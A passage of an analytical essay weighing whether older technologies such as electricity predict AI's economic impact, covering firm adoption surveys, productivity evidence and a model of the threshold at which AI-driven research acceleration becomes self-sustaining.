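Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Newer models have since overtaken both. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's has grown faster.

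Use by American firms has grown more slowly. In the Census Bureau's survey of about 1.2 million businesses, the share using AI was about 18 per cent in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026, according to figures reported in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. Late in 2025, Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools?* (2025) described this share as lower than one might expect from all the talk about AI. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* gave a figure of only 11 per cent in November 2025 and said it had recently fallen, but that estimate gives more weight to firms with more employees and comes from an older question about using AI to produce goods and services, so it is not comparable with the 18 per cent figure.

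A rise of 4 percentage points in eight months is 6 points a year. At that pace, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, so a forecaster might instead assume that the odds of a firm using AI keep growing at the same rate. Half of firms would then use it by late 2029. On that assumption, AI is spreading about two and a half times as fast as electric motors did when their share of factory power rose from 5 to 50 per cent. This comparison probably overstates AI's speed, because a firm counts as a user of AI if one employee asks it to draft an email, whereas the motors' share of factory power measures how much of the machinery ran on electricity.

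Productivity has changed even less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs. He noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and some occupations that had seemed vulnerable to automation were growing. These overall figures can hide losses among particular groups, such as first-time job seekers.

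These figures fit the electricity analogy well, but they are weak evidence against the idea of a threshold. Second Thoughts also expects little change in the next few years, because AI is not yet more adaptable than people. Both views would have predicted small effects by 2026, so these figures should not change their relative odds much.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record is more informative. In 2021, he published a forecast of AI up to 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". Its predictions about society were much less accurate, as he conceded. He later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself and soon far surpasses people. His record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capabilities are easier to predict than their social effects. It also gives some reason to listen to him about capabilities.

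### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Earlier inventions such as the microscope also made research more productive, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues class generative AI with them, as well as with general technologies such as electricity. Unlike a microscope, however, AI might be able to design better versions of itself. If it can, research could speed up without more researchers or computers, and its past pace would no longer be a guide to its future pace.

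The developers report signs of this. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of their claims:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Its researchers estimated in a survey that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive.
- In April 2026, the same model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.
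- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures discoveries. Programmers can write far more code without learning anything new about AI, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. OpenAI's figure is harder to dismiss because the company gave up computing power it could have used for experiments, but the hundredfold increase may have started from almost nothing.

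Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. In their model, better AI raises research effort, more effort produces more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or computers if

return to research × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 means that the index rises by about 4.5 points each time algorithms become twice as efficient. Progress therefore sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires e to be at least 0.15, or about 15 per cent per point.

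To estimate the actual figure, they start from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. If the 16 points gained since then made research four times as productive, each point added about 9 per cent. They think four times is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough. Even at 9 per cent, however, the feedback would turn a 10 per cent improvement in algorithms from outside effort into about 23 per cent, because the better AI would add another 5.6 per cent, which would add 3.2 per cent more, and so on.

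The conclusion is less certain than the two percentages make it look. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when every kind of improvement is counted. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. The 9 per cent is also an average, so recent points may have added more. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had made research four times as productive, each of the last eight would have added 17 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably increasing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

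An acceleration could also stop early. If training an AI has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one of them, making that stage ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by 45 per cent, and making it free only halves the total. Research may also need more computing power for experiments, but local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI could also become much better at writing algorithms, whose results are easy to check, without improving much at nursing or management. The pace of AI research would then depart from past trends while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

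### Where older technologies still help

Older technologies guide some forecasts about AI much better than others.

| Forecast | Value of older technologies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before firms' productivity rises | Good for expecting one, poor for its length | Firms still have to reorganise, but need not replace their buildings |
| Total employment over the next few years | Fairly good so far | People still do most kinds of work |
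| Which tasks AI will do next | Poor | Forecasts based on earlier software failed repeatedly |
| Harm from misuse | Poor | An attacker does not have to wait for firms to adopt AI |
| Pace of AI research | Almost none if AI does most of it | No earlier technology improved itself to that extent |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about misuse, so their case on safety does not depend on slow adoption. They argue that defenders can prepare, for example by fixing weaknesses in software. Thompson is more worried, because AI develops abilities that even its makers did not expect. The average adoption delay in factories does not show who is right, since one person with a dangerous capability may be enough to cause harm.

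Some of the disagreement should shrink as results arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, although even then they expect obstacles outside the technology to limit its effects. Evidence that a new model had transformed several regulated industries within a year or two would challenge their view more directly. They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The models narrowly beat a betting market in the test by Wang and colleagues, but that is not enough to settle the question. Clear, repeated wins over teams of skilled forecasters would count against that prediction.

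People who expect a break should become less confident if firms still take decades to change once AI can do most of the tasks in many occupations, or if displaced workers keep finding well-paid jobs that AI cannot learn. For self-improvement, the most useful evidence would come from an AI company giving some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then comparing what they discovered. If one more point on the index added 5 per cent to a team's discoveries, and the next few models added no more than that, the case for an imminent acceleration would be much weaker. If one more point added 20 per cent, the past pace of AI research would be a poor guide even to the next few years.
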